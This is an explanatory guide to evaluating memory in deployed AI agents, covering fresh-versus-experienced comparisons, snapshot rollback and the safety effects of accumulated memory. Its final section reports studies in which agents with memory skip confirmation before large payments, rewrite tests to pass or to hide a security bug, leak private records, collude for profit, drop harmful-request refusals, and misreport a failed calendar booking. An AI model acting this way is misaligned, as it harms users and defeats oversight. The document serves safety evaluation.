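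Instructions need the same control. In one *Continual-ARC* experiment, the researchers told agents to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it, and run it when the puzzle returned. They gave the same guidance to a copy that they wiped before every puzzle. The table shows how many points of the budget each version saved compared with a wiped copy that had no guidance. The three scaffolds all ran GPT-6 Luna at its low effort setting, and the differences are rounded:

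| Scaffold | Guidance, nothing kept | Guidance and memory | Due to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | 5.0 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| openclaw | 7.2 | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| hermes-agent | −5.1 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

For openclaw, comparing the guided agent with the plain wiped copy overstates memory's contribution, because 7.2 of the 16.6 points gained came from better working habits that need no memory. For hermes-agent, the same comparison understates it. The guidance made the wiped copy worse, so the comparison shows a gain of 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error, although memory contributed three times as much. ExpeL included an earlier version of this test, a control with insights written without practice, which helped no more than having no memory.

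### When the gain is zero

Suppose instead that the support agent resolves 50 tickets with its memory and 50 without it. Jarmak gives three readings of a null result: the effect is small, gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, or the test is too weak to detect the effect. Counting the newly solved and newly failed tickets over several runs shows whether gains and losses are cancelling. If the test may be too weak, the evaluator should report the largest gain still consistent with the data. Jarmak cites an ablation of the instruction files that people write for coding agents, which found no improvement in 288 runs on 17 tasks. The result was useful because the data also ruled out any effect on correctness larger than about 10 to 15 points. A null result with that margin excludes a gain of 0.30 but not Agent A's 0.12.

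An agent may have learned a good deal even if the difference is precisely estimated at zero. The memory system may have failed to save or retrieve the lessons, or the test may not have measured them.

### Lessons that never reached the agent

Some agents save nothing that outlives the session. In *Continual-ARC*, GPT-6 Luna ran in prime-agent for 600 sessions and never wrote to the store that later sessions can read. (Some of prime-agent's built-in tools had failed to load, but the agent could still have written to the store directly.) So the comparison was between two fresh instances, and their scores were the same within the margin of error. An evaluator can detect this before running any test tasks by listing the store's contents.

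The opposite case is a full store that the agent hardly uses. The scaffold that Lorica describes, which listed the right rule on only 40 of 154 returns, was prime-agent running GLM-5.3 Flash. The agent had saved 106 entries, and its results on those returns depended on whether the right one was on the list:

| | Examples bought per puzzle | Budget spent | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the list | 0.88 | 10.6% | 40 of 40 |
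| Rule not on the list | 2.11 | 23.7% | 108 of 114 |

The wiped copy bought 2.29 examples and spent 24.7% of its budget on returning puzzles, so the agent without the right rule on its list did about as well as one with no memory. When the rule was there, the agent spent less than half as much, a benefit that an average over all the returns would mostly hide. The researchers didn't assign the two conditions at random, so the 40 puzzles may have differed in other ways, but a gap this wide suggests that the lessons were good and the scaffold was failing to deliver them.

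Log analysis of this kind can detect a retrieval failure, but a more direct test is to give the agent the right material. In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B received notes and programs written by GLM, with instructions on where to find them, and cut its spending by 34% on new grids for known rules. When the researchers put all 71 saved files into every prompt, about 89,000 tokens, the saving rose to 64%, so the agent had been failing to retrieve much of the useful material in the store.

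Openclaw provides a cheaper version of the same test. When the researchers asked it to save anything useful, it wrote between 47 and 84 notes per run, many of them named after a puzzle. In 329 logged returns to a puzzle, it opened the matching note once. When the instructions named the file and told it to look there first, it usually did, and its spending fell.

Even the right record doesn't always help an agent, and in those cases retrieval isn't the problem. Chen and colleagues tested a coding agent on 99 software bugs, each with a past run that people had labelled as related. Sonnet 4.5 fixed 23 bugs both without memory and with a summary of the related run. Across five versions, which gave it the right summary, a wrong one, the full log, or a free choice from the pool of records, it fixed between 22 and 24. The full log of the right run raised the cost by 70% and shortened the agent's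 work from 70 turns to 50, so the agent explored less on its own without fixing more bugs.

The agent had not ignored the summaries, since it referred to 46% of the file and function names in the right one, compared with 3% in the wrong one. But an agent can read and follow a text without being helped by it, as Jarmak points out about instruction files. Chen and colleagues got a better result, 26 fixes, with the same past run rewritten as a document in four parts (finding the fault, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix). Over three runs, their complete system fixed 27.6%, compared with 24.9% without memory, a difference that could easily be chance.

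Hermes-agent's lessons also reached the model but didn't help. It loaded a saved skill on at least 174 of 175 returns, but the skills mostly contained general advice, and the agent spent about as much as its wiped copy. Better search wouldn't have changed this result, because the problem was what the agent chose to write down.

### Tests that can't show the lessons

When the fresh instance already scores near the maximum, the experienced instance has little room to improve. In the table of GLM's returns, the agent solved 100% of the puzzles with the rule and 95% without it, so the rule looks almost useless by that measure, but with it the agent used less than half the budget. An evaluation on support tickets therefore also needs a measure of effort, such as the number of queries, or a set of harder tickets that the fresh instance often fails.

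A fresh instance may also rediscover the lessons during the test. The wiped copy in *Continual-ARC* did this every time a puzzle came back, by buying examples until it had worked out the rule again. The same could happen to the support agent if a test puts 30 refund tickets in one long conversation. The experienced instance needs two queries for each ticket. The fresh instance needs nine for the first, finds "adj2", and then also needs two, so its average is 2.2 and the difference nearly disappears. With a new conversation and a wiped store for every ticket, the difference is seven queries per ticket. The evaluator can check for rediscovery without rerunning the test, by comparing the two instances on the first refund ticket and then on later ones. If the gap closes, the fresh instance was learning. Wiping doesn't prevent rediscovery within a single ticket, and there only the query count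 can show what the notes saved.

The test tasks may also be unlike the agent's work. After the 200 puzzles, GLM with the guidance about saving programs spent 74% less than its wiped copy on new grids for the 25 rules it had met. On 100 puzzles with rules it had never seen, it spent 7% less, which is within the margin of error. An evaluator with only the unfamiliar puzzles would conclude that the agent had learned nothing, though the result correctly measures whether it got better at new problems. To distinguish learning about familiar tasks from getting better at new ones, the evaluator needs one set of tasks like those in the agent's logs and another set unlike them.

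It also helps to know whether any notes could have raised the score on the second set. *Continual-ARC* gave GLM the 131 program functions from which the 25 known rules are built, more than it could have worked out for itself. GLM used them in fewer than one puzzle in ten and saved nothing on either set. The agent's own notes had therefore probably missed little that would have helped on the unfamiliar puzzles, at least for this model. For the support agent, the evaluator could have an experienced employee write the best possible notes on password resets and give them to a fresh instance. If those notes don't raise the score either, the password tickets could not have shown whether the agent had learned anything about them.

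## When did the gain appear?

Comparing the experienced agent with a fresh one gives a single figure for the effect of everything the agent has stored since deployment. Suppose the support agent resolves 84% of its test tickets with its memory and 54% without it. The 30-point gain could have appeared on its first day or last week. An evaluator who knows the date can look up what the agent wrote that day and check whether anything else changed at the same time, such as the base model.

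A *snapshot* is a dated, complete copy of the agent's memory store and skill library. To find when the gain appeared, the evaluator uses *rollback*, running the agent with an earlier snapshot in place of its current memory. Rolling back to the first day gives the fresh instance.

### Steps of a rollback

1. Save a snapshot at regular intervals, for example every night. It has to cover every place where experience can sit, because last month's notes combined with today's skill library make an agent that never existed.
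2. Pin one model version and one scaffold, and use them for every date.
3. Restore a snapshot in an isolated copy of the agent, built in the same way as the fresh instance, with writing switched off.
4. Run the fixed test tasks from the same starting environment.
5. Compare the score with those of the snapshots before and after it.
6. Where two neighbouring scores differ, read what the agent wrote between those dates.

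Published studies that use rollback to date a gain are rare. The closest comes from Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ManimAgent*, whose agent reads a section of a scientific paper and writes code for a short teaching animation. They let its memory grow over a stream of tasks, froze copies at four sizes, and ran each copy on the same new tasks. A switch disabled the step that would have saved lessons from the test. The memory also records which embedding model built its search index and won't open with a different one, since a snapshot searched in a new way could return different notes. People who did not know which version had made a video judged the agent's first attempts:

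| Entries in memory | First attempts passed | Rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 12.2 |
| 50 | 66.7% | 11.3 |
| 100 | 75.0% | 10.8 |
| 200 | 84.9% | 6.5 |

The rise at 50 entries is weak evidence of learning, because an agent with no memory system passed 68.5% and one with shuffled memory contents passed 69.6%. The score first exceeds both controls at 100 entries. By 200, the agent had roughly caught up with a version that searched a library of example code chosen by people, which passed 83.3%. The agent with its own memory also needed far fewer revisions. Jiang and colleagues show how many entries the agent needed in a laboratory, but their results don't show when a deployed agent would improve.

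### Searching by halving

Suppose the support agent has worked for 64 days and the company has saved a snapshot every night. The evaluator runs each of 50 test tickets three times, for 150 runs per snapshot. The day-0 snapshot resolves the ticket in 81 runs and the day-64 snapshot in 126. Testing the 63 snapshots in between would take 9,450 more runs.

If the score rose in a single jump, the evaluator can test the middle day and narrow the search to the half that contains the jump. A score near 126 means the jump had already happened, and one near 81 means it came later.

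| Snapshot tested | Runs resolved, of 150 | Days on which the jump could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Day 32 | 124 | 1 to 32 |
| Day 16 | 83 | 17 to 32 |
| Day 24 | 127 | 17 to 24 |
| Day 20 | 80 | 21 to 24 |
| Day 22 | 84 | 23 or 24 |
| Day 23 | 125 | 23 |

Finding the day the gain appeared takes six tests, or 900 runs. Doubling the period to 128 days would add only one test. Programmers use the same search to find the change that broke a program, and the version-control tool Git has a command for it, `git bisect`.

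The evaluator then compares the snapshots from days 22 and 23. Suppose that between them the agent edited its refund program and saved a note that refunds for customers with merged accounts are filed under the old account number. A third of the test tickets come from such customers, so the note is the likely cause of the jump. To check, the evaluator adds only the note to the day-22 snapshot, removes only the note from the day-23 snapshot, and tests both again. If the day-22 score rises to about 125 and the day-23 score falls to about 84, the note accounts for the jump. If removing the note lowers the score but adding it does nothing, the note probably works only with the edited program.

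These tests are worth 300 runs because an agent can be wrong about what it learned. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn from failed attempts alone, without a grader's verdict, and then reviewed what the agents had saved. On ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, misidentified the cause of a failure in 46.5% of its memory updates. This setting is harsher than most workplaces, but a note that sounds important still isn't evidence that it raised the score.

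The search also finds only the day the last necessary piece arrived. If the refund program from the first week became useful only once the agent had the note on which account number to give it, the search would still point to day 23.

### Gains without a single date

Halving always ends on a date, even if there was no jump. If the support agent had improved evenly from 81 to 126 over the 64 days, the search would settle near day 32, when the score passes the midpoint. The notes from that day would contain nothing special. The evaluator can recognise this case because a test on day 32 would give about 103, which is not close to either 81 or 126.

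A safer plan is to test every eighth day first. That takes seven snapshots between the two ends, one more than halving requires, and shows the shape of the curve. If one eight-day stretch contains most of the rise, three more tests will find the day.

Noise does more harm here than in a single comparison, because one wrong decision sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. If each of six decisions is right 95% of the time, all six are right only 74% of the time. Mistakes are unlikely with a gain of 30 points and 150 runs per snapshot, but with a gain of 5 points the evaluator would need many more runs for each decision and may do better to report a range of dates.

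Other gains come almost entirely at the start. In *EmbodiedCLBench*, agents in a simulated home practised on zero to six basic tasks before attempting a fixed set of advanced ones. They completed 8% to 10% of the advanced tasks with no practice and 28% to 40% after a single basic task. With more practice, success went up and down without a clear trend in either of two scaffolds, whether the agent kept the full record of its practice or only a written summary. One reason may be that a single task is enough to learn what the simulation allows. At each step the agent picks from a list of actions, some of them impossible, and in a related analysis practice made agents choose impossible actions much less often.

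Nightly snapshots would only show that a gain like this appeared on the first day. The evaluator would need a snapshot after every session in the first days, when the curve is probably steepest, and could save them less often later. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2Evolve*, found a similar pattern with an agent that stores both lessons and tools it has made. Most of the improvement came from a small initial memory, and enlarging it added less and less.

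Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance*, measured a longer rise. Their system stores records of past tool calls, which they call experiences, and turns them into guidance on how to use each tool. On MetaTool, a test of whether a model picks the right tool, the average success rate changed with the number of experiences acquired:

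| Experiences | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 77.3 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 86.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 85.2 | 86.2 |

Performance peaked near nine experiences, fell by 2.3 points, and then mostly recovered. The dip may be chance, since Wang and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, but the flattening after nine is clear enough. Halving would work badly on this curve because the score with three experiences is already past the midpoint between the scores at the two ends. The search would place the gain within the first three experiences and miss another 4.4 points gained between three and nine.

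The same system uses dates to clean up its memory. It discards a date's experiences if scores on the next three dates are all lower. This takes much less compute than rollback because it reruns nothing, but the later tasks may have been harder, so the system can discard good experiences.

Whether a gain can be dated also depends on the test tasks. Zhao and colleagues froze their agents' memories, skills or scaffold settings at successive checkpoints and tested them on new tasks. They also let each agent retry the tasks it had just failed. Some retries succeeded right after the update, so the gain could be dated precisely. On new tasks there was often no gain, and some scores fell as experience accumulated. Extending the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks did not change this. Even when the researchers kept only entries they had checked by hand and found correct, final scores on new tasks were no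 better than with no experience in four of five configurations.

Learning from successes gave larger gains on new tasks, so these flat curves are weak evidence about an agent that gets most of its tickets right. Still, if an evaluator tests snapshots on tickets the agent has already seen, scores may jump sharply on the day the agent saw them without showing whether it improved at its other work.

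### Memory that helps and then hurts

Suppose the support agent resolves 81 of 150 runs on day 0, 126 on day 20, and 82 on day 64. An evaluator who tested only the first and last days would see almost no gain and never start the search. Testing every eighth day would show the rise and the fall, and the evaluator could then use halving on each.

One cause of such a fall is clutter. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) put fixed questions to agents at checkpoints over 50 or more sessions, letting them read their memory but not change it. Accuracy generally declined, at a rate that depended on the memory system. Sometimes the needed facts were still in memory, but similar entries had crowded them out of the search results. In other cases the agent had lost a detail when it summarised its notes. The questions were about facts planted in earlier conversations, so the curves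 show how memory decays, not how agents get better at a job.

A change in the agent's tools can cause a steeper fall. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task on a small calendar, task-list or mail service, and then a second task of the same kind. In some runs, the service changed silently between the two tasks. In one example, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent used the old name, the calendar accepted the request but stored the event without participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting.

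When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with experience of the current version succeeded every time, and agents with experience of the other version succeeded 23% of the time. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience nearly always succeeded, but agents with outdated experience still failed on most tasks. Agents with outdated experience did worse when they had more past tasks to draw on.

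An evaluator who rolls back an agent's memory must also choose which version of the environment to test it in. The same kind of experience led to a score of 100% against one version of a service and 23% against another. Suppose the company moves its refunds out of "adj2" on day 40. If the evaluator tests every snapshot against today's database, the early notes about "adj2" look harmful. Against a copy from day 1, those notes look helpful and the newer ones look harmful. Today's database is the right choice for finding out which notes account for the agent's present ability, while a copy from the period is better for measuring how good the agent was at the time. Either way, all the snapshots in one curve should be tested against the same version.

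Two snapshots can also have the same score but behave differently. *ReplayLens* (2026) describes how moving an agent's memory can leave its accuracy unchanged but alter its decisions. An evaluator comparing neighbouring dates should therefore count the newly solved and newly failed tickets as well as the totals.

### When the model changed too

Suppose the company upgraded the support agent's base model on day 40. Pinning the model removes the upgrade from the rollback, but the company also wants to know how much of the whole improvement came from the upgrade and how much from memory. The evaluator can run four instances, the old and new models each with and without the same memory. Invented scores out of 100 might be:

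| | Fresh | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 45 |
| New model | 55 | 75 |

The total improvement is 35 points, from 40 to 75. The new model alone adds 15 (55 − 40), and memory alone adds 5 (45 − 40). The remaining 15 points appear only when the agent has both.

These 15 points depend on both the model upgrade and the memory, because removing either one removes them. Which one gets credit for them depends on the order of subtraction. If the evaluator counts the upgrade first, the model gets 15 points and memory gets 20. If memory comes first, it gets 5 and the model gets 30. Both versions add up to 35, and no further test of these four instances can show that one is right. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would split the shared points evenly and give the model 22.5 and memory 12.5, but that split is a convention. It is more informative to report 15 points for the model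 alone, 5 for memory alone and 15 for the two together.

The shared part of the gain may arise because the old model rarely opened its notes, as happened with Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's trials, while the new one reads them before every ticket. Without the two-by-two test, a company might credit the notes with all 20 points and expect the same gain after moving them to a cheaper model. If the vendor has already retired the old model, the evaluator can measure only the bottom row and can't say how much of the 20 points is shared.

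*EmbodiedCLBench* has real figures of this shape. These are the percentages of advanced tasks that two models completed in the Codex scaffold:

| | No experience | Full record of practice | Written summary of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 4 | 34 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11 | 52 | 26 |

With the full record, changing the model adds 7 points, experience adds 30, and combining the two adds another 11. With the summary, the model adds 7 and experience adds 29, but combining them subtracts 14, because the model that was better without experience did worse than the other when each used its own summary. In the Hermes scaffold, combining them subtracts 31 with the full record. There are 100 advanced tasks, so each point is one task and the smaller figures are uncertain. Each model also practised separately and wrote its own summary, so the comparison mixes how well a model uses experience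 with the quality of the experience it collected.

In a rollback, both models can read the same snapshot, which removes that problem. But the choice of snapshot matters if the new model has been writing to memory since day 40. A test with the day-39 snapshot measures how well each model uses the old model's notes. The day-64 snapshot also includes whatever the new model added or damaged. Zhu and colleagues found such damage when they replaced the model that maintains an agent's memory partway through some runs and compared them with matching runs without the replacement. Some memory systems lost facts they had previously kept, but those that mainly store and search past text were almost unaffected.

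### What products keep

Many commercial platforms keep earlier versions of memories, usually so that customers can undo mistakes rather than test old copies of an agent. On Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic saves every change to a memory as a separate version that nobody can edit. It also logs which agent and session wrote each version, so an evaluator who has traced a gain to one note can find the ticket it came from.

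The platform versions each memory separately, so it has no snapshot of the whole store. To rebuild the store as it stood on day 23, the evaluator takes the last version of each memory written by that date and leaves out memories the agent had already deleted. The platform also has no restore command, so the evaluator writes the old contents into a new store, which a session can open as read-only.

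Anthropic keeps memory versions for 30 days, and keeps recent versions of memories still in use for longer. On day 64, the complete history goes back only to about day 34. It would not cover the support agent's jump on day 23 unless the company running the agent had exported the versions. A nightly export avoids this problem and saves the work of rebuilding earlier states of the memory.

Offline consolidation can leave a snapshot of the earlier memory. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dreaming job reads one memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a reorganised version to a new store without changing the original. The evaluator can run the same tasks on both stores to measure the job's effect separately from what the agent learned at work. This works only while the original exists, and Anthropic suggests archiving or deleting it once the agent has switched to the new one.

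Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a similar history that is kept longer, for 365 days by default. Each revision records the memory's new text and, if a model generated the change, the information it extracted from the conversation before merging it with the old text. Developers can restore a memory to an earlier revision with one command, or turn revisions off. When someone deletes a memory, its revisions remain available for at most 48 hours. The service also deletes memories when new information contradicts them, so the notes an agent has rejected disappear from its history first, although an evaluator would need them to explain why a score rose and then fell.

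### What deletion removes

Privacy rules remove more of the history. A note about a refund may contain a customer's name, and European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Anthropic lets developers blank out the contents of an old version while keeping the record of who changed it and when. The evaluator can then see that a note existed on day 23 but can't run the agent with it. If the company keeps exported snapshots, it has to delete the customer's data from those too, because the platform can't reach them.

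Deletions can also mislead an evaluator about when the agent's learning changed. Suppose a customer asks the company to erase a note, and the company removes it from the live memory on day 50 but forgets the older snapshots. The score may drop between days 49 and 50 for a reason unrelated to what the agent learned. The evaluator should remove deleted material from every snapshot before comparing them, which respects the customer's request and keeps the comparison fair.

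In other products, deletion by a user matters more than an expiry date. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, the memory of Claude Tag, which works in Slack and is still in beta, has no automatic retention period. If someone tells Claude to forget an entry, Claude no longer reads it, but earlier versions of the memory stay in storage. Deleting the Slack channel removes that channel's memory and transcripts, and disconnecting the workspace removes the rest of the workspace's memory. Archiving the channel or switching Claude off deletes nothing. An administrator who deletes old channels may therefore erase the only record of when an agent learned something, while notes that users thought they had deleted remain in storage.

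If nobody saved the day-23 snapshot, the evaluator is better off reporting the gain between the nearest dates with saved snapshots than having an engineer write a substitute from memory. Xu and colleagues found that a handwritten substitute can change the result. When the earlier task in an agent's history was written by hand and included a single step that checked the outcome, most of the harm from outdated experience disappeared, because agents copied the check along with the old request.

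## Can the comparison show that a deployed agent has become more dangerous?

So far, the experienced and fresh instances have attempted the agent's ordinary work. To find out whether a deployed agent has become more dangerous, an assessor can compare the same two instances but needs different test tasks.

### Capability and propensity

An agent becomes more dangerous if it gains a harmful *capability*, meaning it can do something it could not do at release. Suppose the support agent has noted that the billing system requires a manager's approval for any refund above $500 but allows ten refunds of $500 in a row. A fresh instance doesn't know about this gap and would have to find it. An agent also becomes more dangerous if its *propensity* changes, so that it more often does harmful things it could already do. If impatient customers have led the support agent to write "don't ask for confirmation"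 in its notes, it may send a large refund to the wrong account. The fresh instance could make the same payment, but it would ask for confirmation first.

To measure the capability, the assessor asks both instances to get $5,000 past the approval rule, gives them many attempts, and records whether either ever succeeds. A refusal would hide what an instance can do, so the request must be one the model accepts, such as an authorised security test. To measure the propensity, the assessor gives both instances an ordinary-looking request with a hidden reason to stop, such as a bank account that changed an hour ago, and counts how often each one stops. Urging the agent to try its hardest would invalidate this second test, though it helps in the first.

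Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent practise on real software bugs for three rounds and store the strategies it drew from them. They then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the stored strategies in its prompt. The model (Qwen3-Coder-480B) and the scaffold stayed the same, so the agent without the strategies was a true fresh instance. It refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With the strategies, the agent refused 54.4%, and 20.6% of the attacks succeeded. The fall in refusals is a change in propensity, but the experiment can't show whether the strategies also made the agent better at writing harmful code, because the fresh instance almost always refused.

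Ordinary tickets might reveal neither kind of change. A support agent that stops asking for confirmation may score higher because it closes tickets faster. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for turning past work into skills. Each combination did both harmless tasks and tasks with a harmful goal, while a control did the same tasks with a fixed skill library. Learning skills raised success on the harmless tasks in 15 combinations and raised the completion of harmful goals in 17. A company that compared the methods only by their gain on harmless tasks would have missed the increase in completed harmful goals.

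### Does memory add dangerous capabilities?

*Penetration testers* attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes agents that do this work and a memory layer meant to keep them from repeating discoveries when earlier findings drop out of the model's view in long runs. But the runs were limited by the agent's failure to act on information it already had, not by lost information. It kept repeating searches or varying a tactic when it had what it needed to move forward. If broader tests confirm this pattern, such agents will improve as their models get better at planning, and better memory will add little.

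A standard hacking exercise on an invented network would miss what an agent has learned about one particular target. In the Minecraft ore search, an earlier agent's memory helped chiefly because it recorded where the ore was. A support agent that has worked inside one company for six months may similarly have noted which server holds the old invoices and which account can read them. To test whether such notes help, the assessor needs a copy of the company's own systems for both instances to attack.

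Both instances also need enough attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that an attacker with a small computing budget can substantially raise an agent's score in hacking contests, and that repeatedly refining the prompt has the greatest potential. It recommends that assessors increase the number of repetitions and steps until the score stops rising, which not all evaluations do. A fresh instance that gets three attempts may fail at something it would manage on the twentieth, and the assessor would then attribute to the notes a capability the model already had.

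### Fewer refusals after harmless work

There is much more evidence on propensity. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the before-and-after comparison with seven models. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, on simulated websites or in a simulated household, and then received harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of these requests than before, on all three benchmarks.

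For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same length. These are the percentages of harmful browser tasks that the agents carried out:

| Model | No experience | With experience | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
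| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions had almost no effect, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the rise. The researchers think the cause is that records of harmless work show an agent how to carry out a task but never when to decline one. However, when they read the cases that had turned unsafe, they found that some reflected a change in ability rather than propensity. The stored examples had taught the agent the right output format, so it could now complete an action that had previously failed because of a formatting error. This accounted for 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases in the household simulation and 9.1% on the browser tasks. To separate willingness from ability, an assessor has to read the failures as well as count them.

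*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to the same question but measures something milder. It gave agents a choice between solving a mathematics problem unaided and using a coding tool at a small extra cost. The agents first worked through easy problems, where the tool was rarely worth its cost, and then attempted hard ones. A small model trained to use the tool did so on 57.3% of the hard problems at round zero, when it had no history and so served as the fresh instance, and on 17.2% by the fifth round. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Skipping a tool is hardly dangerous, but a billing agent could drop a safety check in the same way after a hundred tickets on which the check found nothing.

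In a second experiment, eight agents could profit by colluding if enough of them joined in. Collusion rose from round to round when two or four agents were enough. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it. The agents were learning what was profitable, and whether that made them behave worse depended on the rewards.

### Notes that lose their conditions

A billing department rarely gets openly harmful requests. It is more likely to get ordinary requests that happen to be unsafe, and *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on these. Each agent first did one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. In a new session, it received a simulated high-stakes request. Looking at the environment or running an optional check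 would have revealed a reason to stop.

Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With a note, Sonnet 4.6 acted without it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Every note came from a coding chore, but the effect was about as large on requests from everyday life.

The agents went beyond what the user had asked. Someone who says "no need to check with me" to an assistant tidying files would still expect to be asked before a payment of $1.2 million to an unverified account, which was one of the outcomes. The agents' notes left out the situation in which the user gave the instruction. One note by Sonnet 4.6 begins, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A model that compared 599 notes with the original instructions rated 93% of the notes as broader.

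Liang and colleagues also gave agents the original conversation in place of the note, which is a version of the raw-log control. This raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%, usually a smaller increase than the note caused. So some of the harm arises when the agent writes the note and some when it acts on what it remembers.

The same pattern appeared with shortcuts in programming. The agents first spent ten sessions updating outdated tests for code that was correct, which was the right fix. They then faced 348 tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so passing required cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of them without memory and on 74% with its notes. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 points, and Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%. In another set of tasks, the code was faulty and the test was right. In one of these, a permission check gave unknown users administrator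 rights. Agents with notes changed the test to hide this in 33 of 60 runs, while agents without notes did so in none of 15.

The fresh arm in these experiments is sound, but the memories are less realistic because Liang and colleagues scripted the sessions that produced them. They also wrote the high-stakes requests to provoke a failure. The rates therefore show what a note like this can do, but they are little help in estimating how many deployed agents have written one.

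### How the choice of tests changes the result

The size of a safety difference depends heavily on how researchers pick the test tasks. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or skills with copies that could not. On the final tests, the self-rewriting agents completed 47.2% of the tasks and the copies 35.7%. The self-rewriting agents violated a safety rule in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the copies never did.

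That zero comes from the design, because the researchers revised each test up to five times, looking for a version on which the self-modifying agent failed and its copy stayed safe. Across every version they tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). This 8-point difference is still far larger than chance would produce, but the headline figures don't show that only the copy failed in 242 cases. This kind of search is a good way to find out whether a harmful path exists, but its failure rate is not an estimate of how often the agent will do harm at work.

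A test that uses real work can also mislead because the work itself may become riskier over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, the American energy company, in the twenty months before August 2001. The assistant's total of leaks and other violations climbed steadily. The total also climbed for a fresh instance without memory, because the company was nearing collapse and its email was growing more frequent and more sensitive. Without the fresh instance, the assessor would have blamed the whole rise on memory.

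To remove this problem, they tested safety with a rollback, rebuilding the memory as it stood after every 200 interactions and putting the same 40 requests to each snapshot with writing switched off. For memory systems that search the whole history, the share of requests on which memory caused a violation rose to between 30% and 50% on invented records from a medical practice and a university. In a typical failure, the assistant answered one diabetic patient with another's treatment details. A system that kept only recent messages stayed at around 10% to 20%.

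For these rates, the researchers chose requests on which at least one memory system had already failed in a trial run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The rates count requests on which the agent with memory fails and the fresh one doesn't, without subtracting the opposite case, so they aren't net differences. Some difference is also unavoidable, because a fresh instance has no patient records to leak. For an operator, the more useful finding is that the memory system's design determines whether the risk grows.

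### When memory leaves safety unchanged or improves it

Harmless experience does not always make an agent more harmful. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks in an agent's history with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in a later session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results. Mao's later sessions contained only harmless requests, so any harm had to come from an unsafe procedure in the library, whereas Zhao's agents received harmful requests. A harmless history may leave few unsafe procedures in the library and still make an agent more likely to obey a harmful request. The 1.5% average may not hold for every agent. In a separate experiment on two of the combinations, the rate of harm was 16.0% before any malicious task.

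An agent with misleading memories doesn't necessarily become less safe over time either. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading entries among correct ones and asked agents for advice on subjects such as health and money over three rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe advice 84% of the time in the first round and 81% in the third. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, the rates were 85% and 89%. On tasks with tools, the rate rose with or without this feedback. Because the researchers wrote the misleading entries themselves, the experiment shows how agents respond to contaminated memory but not how often memory becomes contaminated.

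Memory can also make an agent safer. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), an agent acting in a physical setting completed 48.7% of its tasks safely when it stored lessons about hazards as procedures, and 28.1% when it stored them as plain facts. Zhao and colleagues found that stored refusals limited the rise in harmful actions, even when mixed with records of harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agent also succeeded less often at harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too much. A safety test therefore needs harmless requests as well, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

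A simple instruction can reduce some of the damage. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the fresh instance's 99.4%.

### Assessing agents already in use

A developer testing a model before release can't test the notes that customers' agents will write later, but it can imitate them with scripted sessions, as Liang and colleagues did, to learn which kinds of note the model handles badly. Al-Tawaha and colleagues observe that safety evaluations of agents with memory typically check whether the agent completes a single scenario safely. Neither approach shows how a particular agent has changed after six months of use. To find that out, the assessor has to run the comparison on that agent's own memory.

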